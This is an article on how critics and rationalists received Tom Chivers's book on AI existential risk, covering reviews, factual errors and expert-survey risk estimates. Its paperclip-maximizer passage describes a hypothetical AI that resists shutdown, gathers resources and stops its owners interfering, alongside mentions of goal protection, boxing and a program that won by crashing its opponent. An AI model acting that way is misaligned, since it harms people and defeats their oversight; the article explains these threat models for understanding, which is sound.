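# Critical reception of Tom Chivers's The AI Does Not Hate You (2019)

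## The book and how Chivers researched it

*The AI Does Not Hate You*, subtitled *Superintelligence, Rationality and the Race to Save the World*, is a popular-science book by the British journalist Tom Chivers. It is about the fear that a very capable artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity, and about the rationalists, the loose community that did most to spread that fear. Weidenfeld & Nicolson published the hardback in London on 13 June 2019. Most reviewers liked the book, but they disagreed over whether Chivers had weighed up the rationalists or accepted them uncritically.

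Chivers was a science journalist with no special training in AI. The Transmitter's *Tom Chivers*, a short biography that predates the book, lists a first-class degree in philosophy from the University of Liverpool, a master's from the Centre of Medical Law and Ethics at King's College London, seven years at the *Daily Telegraph* (2007 to 2014) and three at BuzzFeed UK (2015 to 2018). He had also won a Royal Statistical Society prize for statistical journalism, so he was more comfortable with numbers than most reporters.

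The rationalists are people who try to reason with fewer errors, and they are unrelated to the philosophical school of Descartes and Leibniz. They found one another through LessWrong, a website that opened in 2009, and related blogs. Much of what they read there was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose long series of essays on reasoning, bias and AI is called the Sequences. Yudkowsky never attended college, as John Horgan mentions in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, the danger that an AI far more capable than people pursues goals that lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops that taught the community's reasoning techniques. By January 2020 the movement's public centre was probably Slate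 Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, according to Jesse Singal in *Win A Copy Of A Fascinating Book About Human Rationality, Artificial Intelligence*.

### The title and the paperclips

Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in a chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* that "the AI does not hate you", and doesn't love you either, but that your body contains atoms it could put to another use. The line closes a passage about an AI that can rearrange matter as it likes and so does not need robot armies or blackmail. People usually explain the idea with paperclips, an example that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom used in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003).

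Suppose a company builds a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and the machine is extremely good at working out which actions lead to which results. It ranks plans only by how many paperclips they produce. Switching the machine off would mean few paperclips, so plans that prevent this rank higher. So do plans that bring in money, computing power and steel, and plans that make the machine better at planning. Its owners will object at some point, so plans that stop them from interfering also rank higher. A human body holds about four grams of iron, enough for a few paperclips, and people use land and energy that could go to factories. The gain per person is tiny, but the ranking doesn't count the loss of human lives against it, because nobody included them in the goal. The machine could predict perfectly well that its makers would be horrified, but their horror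 would matter only to the extent that it led them to get in the way.

The argument rests mainly on two premises, which Yudkowsky named when he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which steps of the case he denied. Caplan (2016) printed the list with his replies. The first premise, the orthogonality thesis, is that high intelligence can serve practically any goal, including a stupid one. The second, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, which can harm bystanders without any ill will towards them. Yudkowsky himself linked his aphorism to the paperclips under this second premise, writing that for such a machine leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found that the rest of the first item had too much jargon for him to be sure about it. The argument also requires the machine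 to become powerful enough to get its way before anyone corrects it. Much of Chivers's book covers those further steps.

Chivers also describes a real case on a much smaller scale. Researchers evolved programs to win at noughts and crosses against each other on a very large board. One program began making moves billions of squares away from the play. Its opponent crashed trying to model a board of that size and lost by default.

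### The reporting

The book grew out of a review that Chivers wrote for the *Telegraph* in 2014 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book-length case for AI risk. Chivers told Spencer Greenberg in the podcast episode *Are you a wamb or a nerd?* (2022) that many other reviewers had missed the point and made jokes about *The Terminator*. Paul Crowley, a rationalist who worked at Google, emailed Chivers to say that his review was "not dreadful", and suggested some reading. Over the next couple of years Chivers read the Sequences and the back catalogue of Slate Star Codex, in what he calls an obsession. After AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Chivers wrote a BuzzFeed piece that drew on Yudkowsky's view of the match. A literary agent who had been telling him to write a book then told him to write one about the rationalists.

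Chivers was an enthusiastic reader of the rationalists before he reported on them. His agents, Janklow & Nesbit, gave *The AI Does Not Hate You* a more sensational pitch, promising a look at "a very strange and occasionally sinister internet subculture" in the manner of Jon Ronson's books about odd people and their beliefs.

BuzzFeed UK cut staff in late 2017, and Chivers took voluntary redundancy, partly because he had the book to write. For his research he flew to California, stayed in what he remembers as a grim Airbnb above a nightclub in Berkeley, and tried to persuade people to talk to him. He also introduced himself under his real name on the Slate Star Codex forum on Reddit. One user warned the others off, saying the book would be a hatchet job by the mainstream media. Alexander replied that he had spoken to Chivers, who seemed a reasonable man, and offered to bet $1,000, payable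 to charity, that it would not be. Chivers recalls that the user conceded a couple of years later.

Accounts differ on how much Chivers saw in person. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who appears in the book as a member of the community, wrote in *Book Review* (2019) that Chivers based the book on face-to-face conversations with many of the community's notable figures, in the Bay Area and beyond. Dan Elton, a regular at LessWrong meetups, reviewed the book on the Goodreads page for *The Rationalists*, its working title. As far as Elton could tell, Chivers had met a few people in the Bay Area and gone to one LessWrong meetup in Britain. Elton wished Chivers had gone to some of the parties. Chivers's own account, that "a few people were kind enough" to give interviews, is closer to Elton's.

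Those few included Anna Salamon, who ran CFAR and talked with Chivers at length, and Buck Shlegeris, a young MIRI employee. Shlegeris told Chivers that a book on the topic could be good, and that he could surely write it himself if he could jump into Chivers's body. Chivers also interviewed critics, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, according to a Goodreads reviewer called Gavin. Gavin thought the critics' arguments were poor and said better critics were available.

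Chivers's interviews left a large gap around Yudkowsky, who, as Aaronson understood it, had agreed only to answer technical questions by Skype. Chivers therefore had to rely on published writing and other people's accounts to describe Yudkowsky himself and his standing among his readers. Another senior rationalist met Chivers briefly but would not go on the record. He feared that if too many people heard about AI risk, it would become, like IQ, a subject of endless political quarrels with little science in them. This wariness helps explain why so much of Chivers's research was reading.

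### What the book contains

The book has an introduction and 42 short chapters in nine parts, according to the table of contents published by Barnes & Noble. The introduction takes its title from a remark by Crowley, "I don't expect your children to die of old age", which can mean that they will die young or that they will not die. Part 1 introduces the community and the "cosmic endowment", the enormous number of future lives that could exist if humanity survives long enough to spread into space.

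Part 2, "The Paperclip Apocalypse", takes up nearly a third of the book. Chivers covers the history of AI and the forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a person can. He then sets out the argument step by step, often putting the conclusion in the chapter title, as in "You can be intelligent, and still want to do stupid things" and "If you want to achieve your goals, not dying is a good start". One chapter discusses why a machine would protect its goals from being changed, using the example of Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast before the Sirens could alter what he wanted. Later chapters cover runaway self-improvement, which rationalists call "foom", and the hope of keeping a dangerous system in a box.

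A reader who came for the robots may wonder why the next 65 pages are about human thinking. Chivers's explanation, in the interview with Greenberg, is that Yudkowsky wanted to explain why AI was a problem, found that he first had to explain what intelligence was, then how it differed from the human kind, and ended up building a whole worldview. The book follows him. Part 3 is about Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief when evidence comes in:

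$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here $H$ is the hypothesis and $E$ is the evidence. If 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a test catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 89 of the 990 healthy people, then only 9 of the 98 who test positive are ill, about 9 per cent. The 10 in 1,000 is the base rate, and people who forget it get badly frightened by a positive result. Part 3 also covers utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for everyone's welfare.

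Part 4, which follows the discussion of Bayes, covers cognitive biases. They include the availability heuristic (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind), the planning fallacy (expecting one's own projects to finish sooner than they do) and scope insensitivity (caring hardly more about a large disaster than a small one). The last, which Chivers calls the most important, is that knowing about biases can make a person more biased. Part 5 covers habits meant to help, such as "making beliefs pay rent", which means keeping only beliefs that predict something observable. Chivers also wrote a chapter on Occam's razor but cut it.

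In Part 6 Chivers returns to the rationalists and describes the "semi-death" of LessWrong as its writers scattered to other sites. In LessWrong's *Discussion thread* on the book, one of the people who ran the site pointed out that much of the material dates from 2017 and that Chivers doesn't cover the site's relaunch, which they had announced that June. In Part 7, "Dark Sides", he spends about thirty pages on whether the rationalists are a cult and on their troubles over feminism and neoreaction, a far-right, anti-democratic online movement, some of whose writers argued on rationalist sites.

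Part 8 covers effective altruism, a movement that overlaps with the rationalists and tries to do the most good per pound or per hour. In Part 9, "The Base Rate of the Apocalypse", Chivers works out his own view. He estimates the danger numerically and tries the internal double crux, a CFAR exercise in which a person lets two conflicting parts of their mind argue in turn. The exercise leaves him more frightened than before. He concludes that there is a small but real chance that people will look back and think Yudkowsky, Bostrom and LessWrong saved the world. Marginal Revolution's *The AI Does Not Hate You* reproduced this passage before the book was published.

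### Editions and titles

Americans had trouble getting the book, although it is largely about people in California. The LessWrong thread began with a warning that Amazon sold the Kindle edition only to customers with British or European accounts. Aaronson could not buy the book in October 2019, and the British hardback had only recently reached Amazon's American site. The following January, Singal was giving copies away and told his readers that the book was difficult to buy in the United States. Chivers told Greenberg in January 2022 that there was still no American edition. Americans who reviewed the book in its first year had usually made some effort to get it, and those most likely to do so already cared about the rationalists.

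Hachette released the paperback on 7 January 2021 under a new title, *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*, and with a new subtitle, *Superintelligent AI and the Geeks Who Are Trying to Save Humanity's Future*. It is the same book, though some catalogues are confusing on this point. Schweitzer, a German bookseller, dates an e-book with the later title to June 2019, which is probably the original e-book under its new name, and Janklow & Nesbit's *Tom Chivers* treats the two titles as separate books. Answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2021, Chivers said that a new editor thought the book was more about the community than about AI, but he suspected that weak sales were the real reason for the change. Crowley added that many people had seen the first title and assumed the book was about how AI is good.

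The publisher changed its description to match. It had described the hardback as "a book about AI and AI risk" and, "more importantly", about a community, but described the paperback as being only about the community.

Chivers plainly likes the people in the book. In 2021 he said that he was "rationalist-adjacent" rather than a rationalist, partway out in a set of circles centred on Yudkowsky and Alexander. Aaronson predicted that critics would call him a closet rationalist. But someone who despised the rationalists would hardly have read the Sequences to the end, and it is hard to restate an argument properly without some willingness to see its appeal. How Chivers handled objections is a better test of the book's fairness. A sympathetic account can still be fair if it presents the best objections as the people who hold them would, and lets an objection stand where the reply is weak. It is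 credulous if it takes the objections second-hand from the rationalists with a rebuttal attached, which is roughly what another Goodreads reviewer, Tom H., thought he had read. Readers can check the treatment of AI risk for themselves because the book lays out the argument. They have much less to go on when judging how the community behaved, and a lot depends on whether Chivers found the people who had reason to complain.

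## What the press and the rationalists said of the book

Reviewers in newspapers and magazines mostly liked the book, and were more interested in whether AI might kill everyone than in whether Chivers had been fair to the rationalists. The rationalists, who had more at stake, liked it too, but several also checked it for mistakes.

### The press

The least enthusiastic professional review was Steven Poole's *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*, published in the *Spectator* on 26 October 2019. Poole called Chivers's book a "pleasantly journalistic if rather dishevelled account" of the rationalists' rise. He preferred *Human Compatible*, a new book on the danger of AI by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had written a standard textbook on AI, and found it "more nutritiously reasoned and orderly".

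Poole was unenthusiastic about AI. He thought the best systems of 2019 could beat people at chess and roughly match them at reading some medical scans, but that much of what companies sold as AI still depended on hidden human labour. He also wondered whether the rationalists were a millenarian movement, expecting the world to end soon, or even, as one sceptic put it, a "sex cult". He still thought people should take the risk from AI seriously, as they should a big asteroid strike, which is unlikely but could wipe them out. Poole introduced Russell as someone "not among the cultists", which made *Human Compatible* a convenient choice for readers who wanted the argument about AI risk without the rationalist community.

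Other readers also criticized the book's structure. On Goodreads, a reviewer called Henne thought that Chivers should have written either a portrait of the community or a book on AI, because the two felt unnatural together. Tom H. found much of the second half disconnected. These flaws need not make the book unfair. Poole's remark that Russell had reasoned better is more damaging, because it concerns the argument.

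Reuters Breakingviews, the news agency's financial commentary service, was warmer in June 2019. In *Why an AI apocalypse could happen*, Robyn Mak called the book "fascinating" and concluded that governments need to regulate new technology. According to Mak, the book explains why superintelligence is an existential threat potentially greater than nuclear weapons or climate change. Chivers was more cautious in his own conclusion, which Marginal Revolution had printed in April. He did not think AI was "definitely going to destroy humanity", only that the chance was too large to ignore. Mak's "potentially" reduces the difference, but the review's opening paragraph still makes Chivers sound more alarmed than he was.

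The Anglican weekly *Church Times* gave the book a leading article on 26 July. *Mind of its own* (2019) borrows several things from Chivers, including the enchanted brooms in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keep fetching water because Mickey Mouse never told them when to stop. It also reports that about a fifth of AI researchers expect AGI to end in existential catastrophe. The leader then discusses satnavs, computer-generated school essays and the arms industry, and calls for a coherent ethical framework. It doesn't judge the book or mention the rationalists as a group. Chivers credited them with making AI risk a mainstream concern, and it is a small example of that shift that a church newspaper reported such a figure without mentioning them.

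The only available text from the *Times*, *TLS* and *Big Issue* reviews is the extracts that Hachette UK, the publisher's parent company, chose for its website, which omits the reviewers' names. The *Times* called the book "An intellectual history of our times" and the *Big Issue* called it "Excellent". Such extracts can't show what a reviewer disliked, because a publisher picks them to sell the book and can leave out criticism. A publisher could, for example, quote "pleasantly journalistic" from Poole's sentence and omit the rest.

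The *TLS* extract is longer, and Hachette UK marks two cuts in it. The reviewer found the book "informative" and thought Chivers wrote "movingly" about his fears for the future, but also that he "follows a formula" developed by the people who covered Silicon Valley for *Wired* magazine in the 1990s. This last remark comes immediately after one of the cuts. It might be neutral or part of a complaint, since *Wired* was famously keen on its subjects in those years. The same web page carries praise from authors, including Jon Ronson and the mathematician Hannah Fry, and from Raia Hadsell, a research director at DeepMind, whose whole comment is "Brilliant". Publishers usually ask for such endorsements, so they are weak evidence of how independent critics received the book.

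Both the *TLS* and the *Church Times* picked out the scene in which Chivers cries. While doing the internal double crux with Anna Salamon of CFAR, he finds that he can imagine his children's lives in a hotter world, where they would probably still have jobs, but he can't imagine their lives after AGI and so can't advise them. "I'm scared for my children," he says, and apologises for his tears. Salamon tells him that she cries at about half the workshops she runs. Gavin and Henne both quoted parts of the scene on Goodreads. It is probably the best-written scene in the book, but it shows how Chivers felt about AI risk and doesn't show how large the risk is.

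The book also made a list of the best books of 2019, although accounts differ over which newspaper compiled it. A notice from Chivers's agents, Janklow & Nesbit, is headlined *Tom Chivers in Sunday Times Best Books of the Year*, but its text names "The Times' Sunday Review". The two newspapers are separate but have the same owner, and the *Times* doesn't come out on Sundays. An author biography on the bookseller Schweitzer's website describes the book as one of the *Times*'s science books of 2019, so the list was probably in the *Times* and probably covered only science books.

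### The rationalists

Many rationalists had expected worse. Gavin, whose Goodreads review is among the most detailed, listed harms a journalist might have done that Chivers had avoided. By Gavin's account, Chivers hardly bothered with amateur psychoanalysis of Silicon Valley, ignored a Reddit forum devoted to insulting the rationalists, and brought up polyamory often but without malice. Gavin also wrote that Chivers never comments on anyone's appearance, though the same review quotes him on Buck Shlegeris's "excitingly coloured hair". One LessWrong commenter was somewhat impressed by how the book had turned out, given how suspicious many people had been.

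Rationalists still thought well of the book in 2021. That March, a LessWrong post invited members to question Chivers on the Effective Altruism Forum and recalled that the community had generally received the book well. The post also mentioned a recent conflict with "certain journalists". A few weeks earlier, the *New York Times* had published an article about Scott Alexander that many rationalists thought unfair, and one Goodreads reviewer found Chivers refreshing by comparison.

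Aaronson gave the book its most enthusiastic review, calling it "a triumph" in October 2019. As far as he knew, almost no other outsider had assessed the rationalists' ideas "on a scale from true to false, rather than from quirky to offensive". He thought Chivers's training in philosophy had helped. In his view, Chivers didn't mind thought experiments about torture or people who were cold or odd towards him, and felt he had to understand a complicated argument and repeat it correctly before attacking it. Chivers replied in the comments that he was honoured and that Aaronson had clearly understood what he was trying to do.

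The true-to-false scale describes Chivers's aim well, but it's a weaker reason for calling the book a triumph, because a writer can ask whether an idea is true and then accept the answer too quickly. Aaronson, whom the book portrays sympathetically, still didn't know whether AI would threaten civilisation in his lifetime, or even within 500 years, and he did not say that Chivers had got the answer right.

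Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, was more exacting in his review, *The AI Does Not Hate You* (24 October 2019). He said he knew many of the people in the book and had been mostly an insider since 2012. He normally avoids books by science writers because he suspects them of telling good stories about subjects they don't understand deeply. He wrote that Chivers's understanding "doesn't quite qualify as deep", but that Chivers had read a surprising amount and kept to what he understood. McCluskey often thought "that's close, but not quite right" as he read, but he usually blamed the rationalists for explaining themselves badly or being confused.

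One of McCluskey's longer objections is to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in effective altruism, that Chivers describes in the book. Under Karnofsky's proposed treaties, companies would submit any AGI design to outside scrutiny before switching it on. Chivers mentions that firms might lie, but McCluskey thought the number of designs was a bigger problem. The proposal works if there are only a few launches, as with the first atomic bomb, but software developers might make hundreds of plausible attempts and change their system every day. If inspectors had to approve each version, the delays would give everyone a reason to cheat. This is a useful point about treaties, but Chivers seems to have reported Karnofsky's view correctly.

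McCluskey ended by wishing that Chivers and Yudkowsky would write a book together, and praised this one as "a close substitute for such a collaboration". That description might put off readers who want an independent account of Yudkowsky's ideas.

David Wood is a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans, and he often quotes Yudkowsky in his talks. In *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World* (24 June 2019), he found the book "friendly, fair-minded, and (occasionally) critical". He knew about half of the material well and another 30 per cent less well, and about 20 per cent was new to him. The book didn't change his mind on anything, but it made him curious about CFAR's courses. He was grateful for the short chapters, because he had often started LessWrong essays and given up long before reaching the point.

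Wood said that he shared the worry about AI. He recommended the book to people unsure what to think of the rationalists, and promised them "good reasons to counter the voices of those critics" who belittle the community. If they ended up more worried, he thought that was "no bad thing". His word "fair-minded" should carry somewhat less weight because he was recommending the book partly to help readers answer the rationalists' critics.

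On LessWrong, one of the people who ran the site was pleased with the book and had read a sentence from it about rationalists and small talk to several colleagues, who all thought it was about right. Another commenter thought Chivers had taken the AI arguments seriously and still written an honest account, without lazy jokes about nerds.

Several of these reviews mention recommending or giving the book to relatives. The person from LessWrong had recommended it to their parents. Aaronson had heard of rationalists giving copies to relatives to explain how they had chosen to spend their lives, and Elton was thinking of doing the same. People give a book like that because it explains them accurately and kindly. The rationalists are the best judges of whether Chivers described their beliefs accurately, so their approval is good evidence that he did, but much weaker evidence that he questioned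 them hard enough.

### Errors and omissions

The most obvious mistake is Chivers's repeated reference to "UCLA Berkeley", which doesn't exist. UCLA and Berkeley are separate campuses of the University of California. He also places a comment thread on LessWrong that was on Slate Star Codex, apparently because an interviewee had given him the wrong impression. Gavin added that Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, had not been "doing" machine learning in China, and Henne noticed quite a few errors. These slips suggest hurried editing, but correcting them wouldn't change the book's account of the rationalists.

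The book's omission of LessWrong's revival matters a little more, because Chivers writes in his chapter on the community's dispersal that it has no central hub. The person from LessWrong conceded that this was still partly true in 2019, and that the revival's success may not have been obvious during Chivers's research. Elton also noticed the omission. A reader of the book would think the site was nearly dead, but it was active and hosted a discussion correcting Chivers.

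Chivers's explanation of the decline also divided his reviewers. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who compared the early rationalists to the staff of Xanadu, a hypertext project whose members insisted on doing everything differently, down to how they arranged their screens. Elton thought this was the strongest criticism of the community in the book, and cited LessWrong as something rationalists had built from the ground up. McCluskey thought the criticism partly explained the failure of two rationalist start-ups, MetaMed and Arbital, but did not fit LessWrong, which had mostly copied sites such as Reddit. McCluskey is right about LessWrong, which originally ran on adapted Reddit code.

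A more serious error is the claim that Yudkowsky and the rationalists are "thoroughgoing utilitarians". McCluskey called this "a bit misleading". He wrote that most leading rationalists are consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Utilitarians are consequentialists who count only welfare and add it up across everyone. Other consequentialists could also care about, say, how equally people share that welfare. Most leading rationalists also accept moral uncertainty, meaning that they give some weight to several moral theories. Someone who is 60 per cent confident in utilitarianism might still refuse to do something that is slightly better on utilitarian grounds but seriously wrong under every rival theory.

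Chivers turned the rationalists' habit of utilitarian-style calculation into a complete moral doctrine, which made them easier to criticize than they should have been. On Goodreads, a reviewer called Matt, who disagreed with almost everything they believe, wrote that "they're all utilitarians" and that utilitarianism appeals mainly to people who are more comfortable with numbers than with human beings. Matt may have thought so already, but the book would have confirmed it. Chivers was partly right, because McCluskey accepts that most rationalists endorse this kind of calculation, including some of its controversial results.

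McCluskey's complaint about CFAR concerns the book's structure. Chivers's seven chapters on biases end with the warning that knowing about them can backfire, which may leave a reader wondering what the chapters were for. McCluskey answered that reading about biases is often not enough, and that many insiders see CFAR's exercises as the next step. Chivers does describe one exercise, the internal double crux, but only much later, when he is trying to sort out his feelings about AI, and he doesn't connect it to the earlier problem. McCluskey guessed that it represented "maybe 3%" of what CFAR taught, and compared Chivers to a blind man giving a very clear description of the upper half of an elephant's trunk.

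McCluskey's complaint is fair, and one LessWrong commenter also wanted more on practical rationality. In Chivers's account, the rationalists discovered that their main project could backfire and then moved on. But McCluskey says only that CFAR was trying to solve the problem, and gives no evidence that it succeeded. A fuller chapter would have needed to cover whether CFAR's workshops made anyone less biased.

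Gavin thought that Chivers overemphasised Yudkowsky. Four other people whose work had influenced Gavin more get one passing mention each, among them the pseudonymous essayist Gwern and the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg. Another reader, Hamish, had most looked forward to reading about Gwern but learned nothing about him. This emphasis makes a scattered movement look like one man and his followers, and it encourages readers to accept or reject AI risk based on what they think of Yudkowsky, whom Chivers knew mainly through his writing. Gavin forgave Chivers because he thought the movement was "a huge illegible mess".

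The book has a similar, smaller problem in its treatment of effective altruism. Andrii Zakharov accepted that effective altruism and rationalism overlap but thought Chivers had lumped them too closely together, because the average effective altruist and the average LessWrong user have very different personalities. Gavin disliked phrases such as "the Rationalist Effective Altruist Buck Shlegeris". That label is accurate, since Shlegeris belonged to both groups, but such phrases could lead a newcomer to think that anyone who gives money to a malaria charity on effective altruist advice is likely to worry about the risk from AI.

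Almost all these corrections come from people in or near the community, who would quickly notice Chivers misdescribing their ethics or leaving out their website. They found so little wrong, which counts in his favour, but they were less likely to notice where he had been too generous to them.

### The Goodreads ratings

By June 2026, 429 Goodreads users had rated the book, giving it a mean of about 3.8 stars out of five. A little over two-thirds gave it four or five stars. There were 104 five-star ratings, 190 four-star, 100 three-star, 30 two-star and 5 one-star.

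These people chose to read and rate the book, so they don't represent the public, or even everyone who read it. They also used the stars to measure different things. Ostap disagreed with most of the ideas and thought less of the rationalists after reading about them, but gave Chivers four stars for showing how they think. He took one off because Chivers had used a tenth of the book to retell Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Tessa enjoyed the book but gave it two stars because she thought Chivers had given too little space to critiques of AI risk and of the community. Tom H. hesitated between one star and two, and decided that one would mostly reflect his dislike of the rationalists.

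Some of the disappointment was about the book's subject rather than its fairness. One reader, writing in July 2020, had wanted a book about AI and learned "little to nothing" about it. Ostap had also expected a book about AI, and noted that Chivers seemed to have expected the same.

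## Does the book test the case for AI risk?

Chivers reached his own view of AI risk by two routes, the internal double crux and surveys of AI researchers.

### The internal double crux

Chivers could follow Bostrom's arguments, but thinking about them gave him an instinctive "yuck", and the exercise was a way to find out why. In the passage Henne quotes on Goodreads, Chivers speaks for his sceptical side. He says his children might die to make way for paperclip factories, become uploaded minds, or end up as pets. Guessing what a superintelligence would do with the world seems to him as pointless as a gorilla guessing what humans would do with it. Then he pauses, as Salamon has instructed, and finds that fear for his children is behind his whole reaction.

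In this passage the sceptical side gives no reason to think that AI is safe. Chivers had apparently mistaken dread for doubt, a mistake that makes people underestimate danger. Recognising the mistake removes a bad reason for disbelief, but it doesn't show that the danger is real. By Bayes' theorem, which he explains earlier in the book, evidence should raise a probability only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A father who had spent years reading about the end of the world would probably be frightened whether or not AI was dangerous.

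Tom H. liked these last chapters more than the rest and wanted a whole book about how it feels to force oneself to accept uncomfortable truths. Andrii Zakharov, who already knew the ideas, called the story of how Chivers came to take the risk seriously "quite weak" and didn't change his own mind.

### The 14 per cent estimate

Gavin reports the estimate this way. About 80 per cent of technical researchers think AGI is 90 per cent likely within a century, and 17 per cent think it will be highly negative, so the best guess is a 14 per cent chance of catastrophic AGI, with very large error bars. The multiplication is

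$$0.80\times0.17=0.136$$

The calculation leaves out the 90 per cent. Including it gives about 12 per cent, though that assumes the other 20 per cent of researchers gave AGI no chance at all.

A bigger problem is that both numbers, as Gavin words them, are shares of researchers. The share of people who hold an opinion isn't the probability that they are right, and it leaves out how confident each person is. If 17 researchers in 100 think catastrophe is 60 per cent likely and the other 83 put it at 1 per cent, their average probability is about 11 per cent. If all 100 put it at 17 per cent, the average is 17 per cent, even though nobody expects a catastrophe.

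The slip may be in Gavin's paraphrase. In an Irish Times article, *Maybe the Rationalists are right*, Chivers wrote that researchers "on average" put the chance of existential catastrophe at 15 to 20 per cent. The *Church Times* turned this average probability into a fifth of researchers expecting disaster. Chivers also gave the median answer on timing, that AGI was 90 per cent likely by 2075.

Both figures match a survey that Müller and Bostrom reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), so he probably used it. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to about 550 people in four groups. They asked when there would be a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked people to assume that such a machine would exist at some point, and to divide 100 per cent between five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad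 (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of the machine | Mean probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

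The estimate depends heavily on which experts are asked. Using the most-cited authors' figure of 8 per cent instead of 17 gives about 6 per cent. The choice of average also matters, because a few very high answers pull up a mean. In a later survey from 2016, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites alongside this one, the median expert put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent. Using that figure would lower the estimate to 4 per cent.

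Multiplying two averages also ignores any correlation between the estimates behind them. Suppose one researcher is certain that AGI will come this century and gives a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does, while another gives 60 per cent and 4 per cent. The averages are 80 and 17 per cent, which multiply to 13.6 per cent. Multiplying each researcher's own figures first gives overall risks of 30 and 2.4 per cent, which average 16.2 per cent. The survey may have this problem, because the people at the AGI conferences expected AGI soonest and were also the most worried.

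Who ran the survey matters more than these calculations. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences behind the first two groups, which supplied 115 of the 170 replies. Chivers had learned much of the argument from Bostrom, and he seems to have checked it against a poll that Bostrom helped to run, largely among people who had attended those conferences. The results from the philosophy conference reduce this concern somewhat, because its participants still gave an average of 18 per cent, though Müller and Bostrom describe them as often critical of big claims about progress in AI.

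Later surveys haven't settled the matter. When the research group AI Impacts polled AI researchers, some complained that the questions and the group's funding from effective altruist organisations had biased the results towards alarm, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team wrote in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the answers differed greatly from the headlines about extinction. An open question can't yield a probability, but researchers who believed there was a one in six chance of everyone dying would probably mention it.

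Averages also hide how widely experts disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Averaging their estimates gives about 50 per cent, which neither of them believes.

Chivers had an answer to much of this. Even if the researchers had overestimated the risk by a factor of ten, he wrote in the Irish Times, his children would still face a 1 or 2 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe. Their chance of dying in a road accident was about 0.5 per cent, and he spent a lot of time worrying about that. On his figures, the researchers would have to be too high by a factor of 30 or 40 before AI became the smaller danger. This is a better argument than the 14 per cent because it needs only a very rough number. But it won't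 persuade anyone who agrees with LeCun, and the road accident figure, unlike the AI estimate, is based on decades of data.

Gavin thought the estimate was too low. He found the book's arguments for the risk clearly stronger than those against it, and thought Chivers was too modest to multiply them out himself "in the face of big expert surveys". Still, Chivers had started below 1 per cent, and Gavin thought readers were lucky that a journalist had moved so far. Multiplying the arguments out means estimating how likely it is that AGI arrives, that its goals are wrong, that it becomes powerful enough to get its way, and that nobody corrects it in time. If each step is 80 per cent likely, the risk is 41 per cent, but if each is 60 per cent likely, it is 13 per cent. A journalist with no training in AI has no good way of choosing between 60 and 80, so it was reasonable for Chivers to defer to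 somebody, but his readers needed to know who had answered the survey.

### The critics in the book

Tom H. mainly complained that Chivers took his objections from the rationalists' own sources and was "immediately ready with their counterargument". Aaronson thought Chivers constantly challenged the rationalists he met, often with points that would refute their worldview if they held up. Both could be right, since Chivers can challenge rationalists with an objection and still give them the last word by printing their reply.

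At least once, Chivers left a doubt unresolved. Henne quotes a conversation in which an interviewee says that a community of very similar people is vulnerable to a bad idea, just as a field of identical plants is vulnerable to a virus. Chivers asks whether AI risk is such an idea. The man isn't sure, but thinks it is worth worrying about. The question is a good one, but it is more about why rationalists believe in AI risk than whether they are right.

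Chivers interviewed Brooks, so he got some of his criticism first-hand. Gavin disliked Brooks's claim that nobody worried about AI safety had ever worked in AI. Brooks had similarly said, in an interview excerpted in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), that prominent worriers such as Stephen Hawking "don't work in AI themselves". As a general claim this was already wrong. Chivers's own article names three counterexamples: Stuart Russell and two of DeepMind's three founders, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis. Brooks made a better point in the same interview, that people who work in AI know how hard it is to turn anything into a working product. That is at least evidence about how soon AGI might come.

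Gavin's preferred critics were two pseudonymous bloggers, Nostalgebraist and "Beth Zero", though he conceded that anonymous strangers may not suit a mass-market book. Nostalgebraist objects to alignment, the project of giving AI goals that are safe for people. In the passage Gavin quotes, the blogger treats it as a new name for some of the oldest problems about how to live and act among others, which philosophers, economists and game theorists have long worked on. Nostalgebraist would be glad to see an "Alignment monastery" carry on the work for centuries, but doubts that it would ever succeed, let alone on schedule. This is a strong objection to the rationalists' plans, but if it is right, the danger from AI is probably greater.

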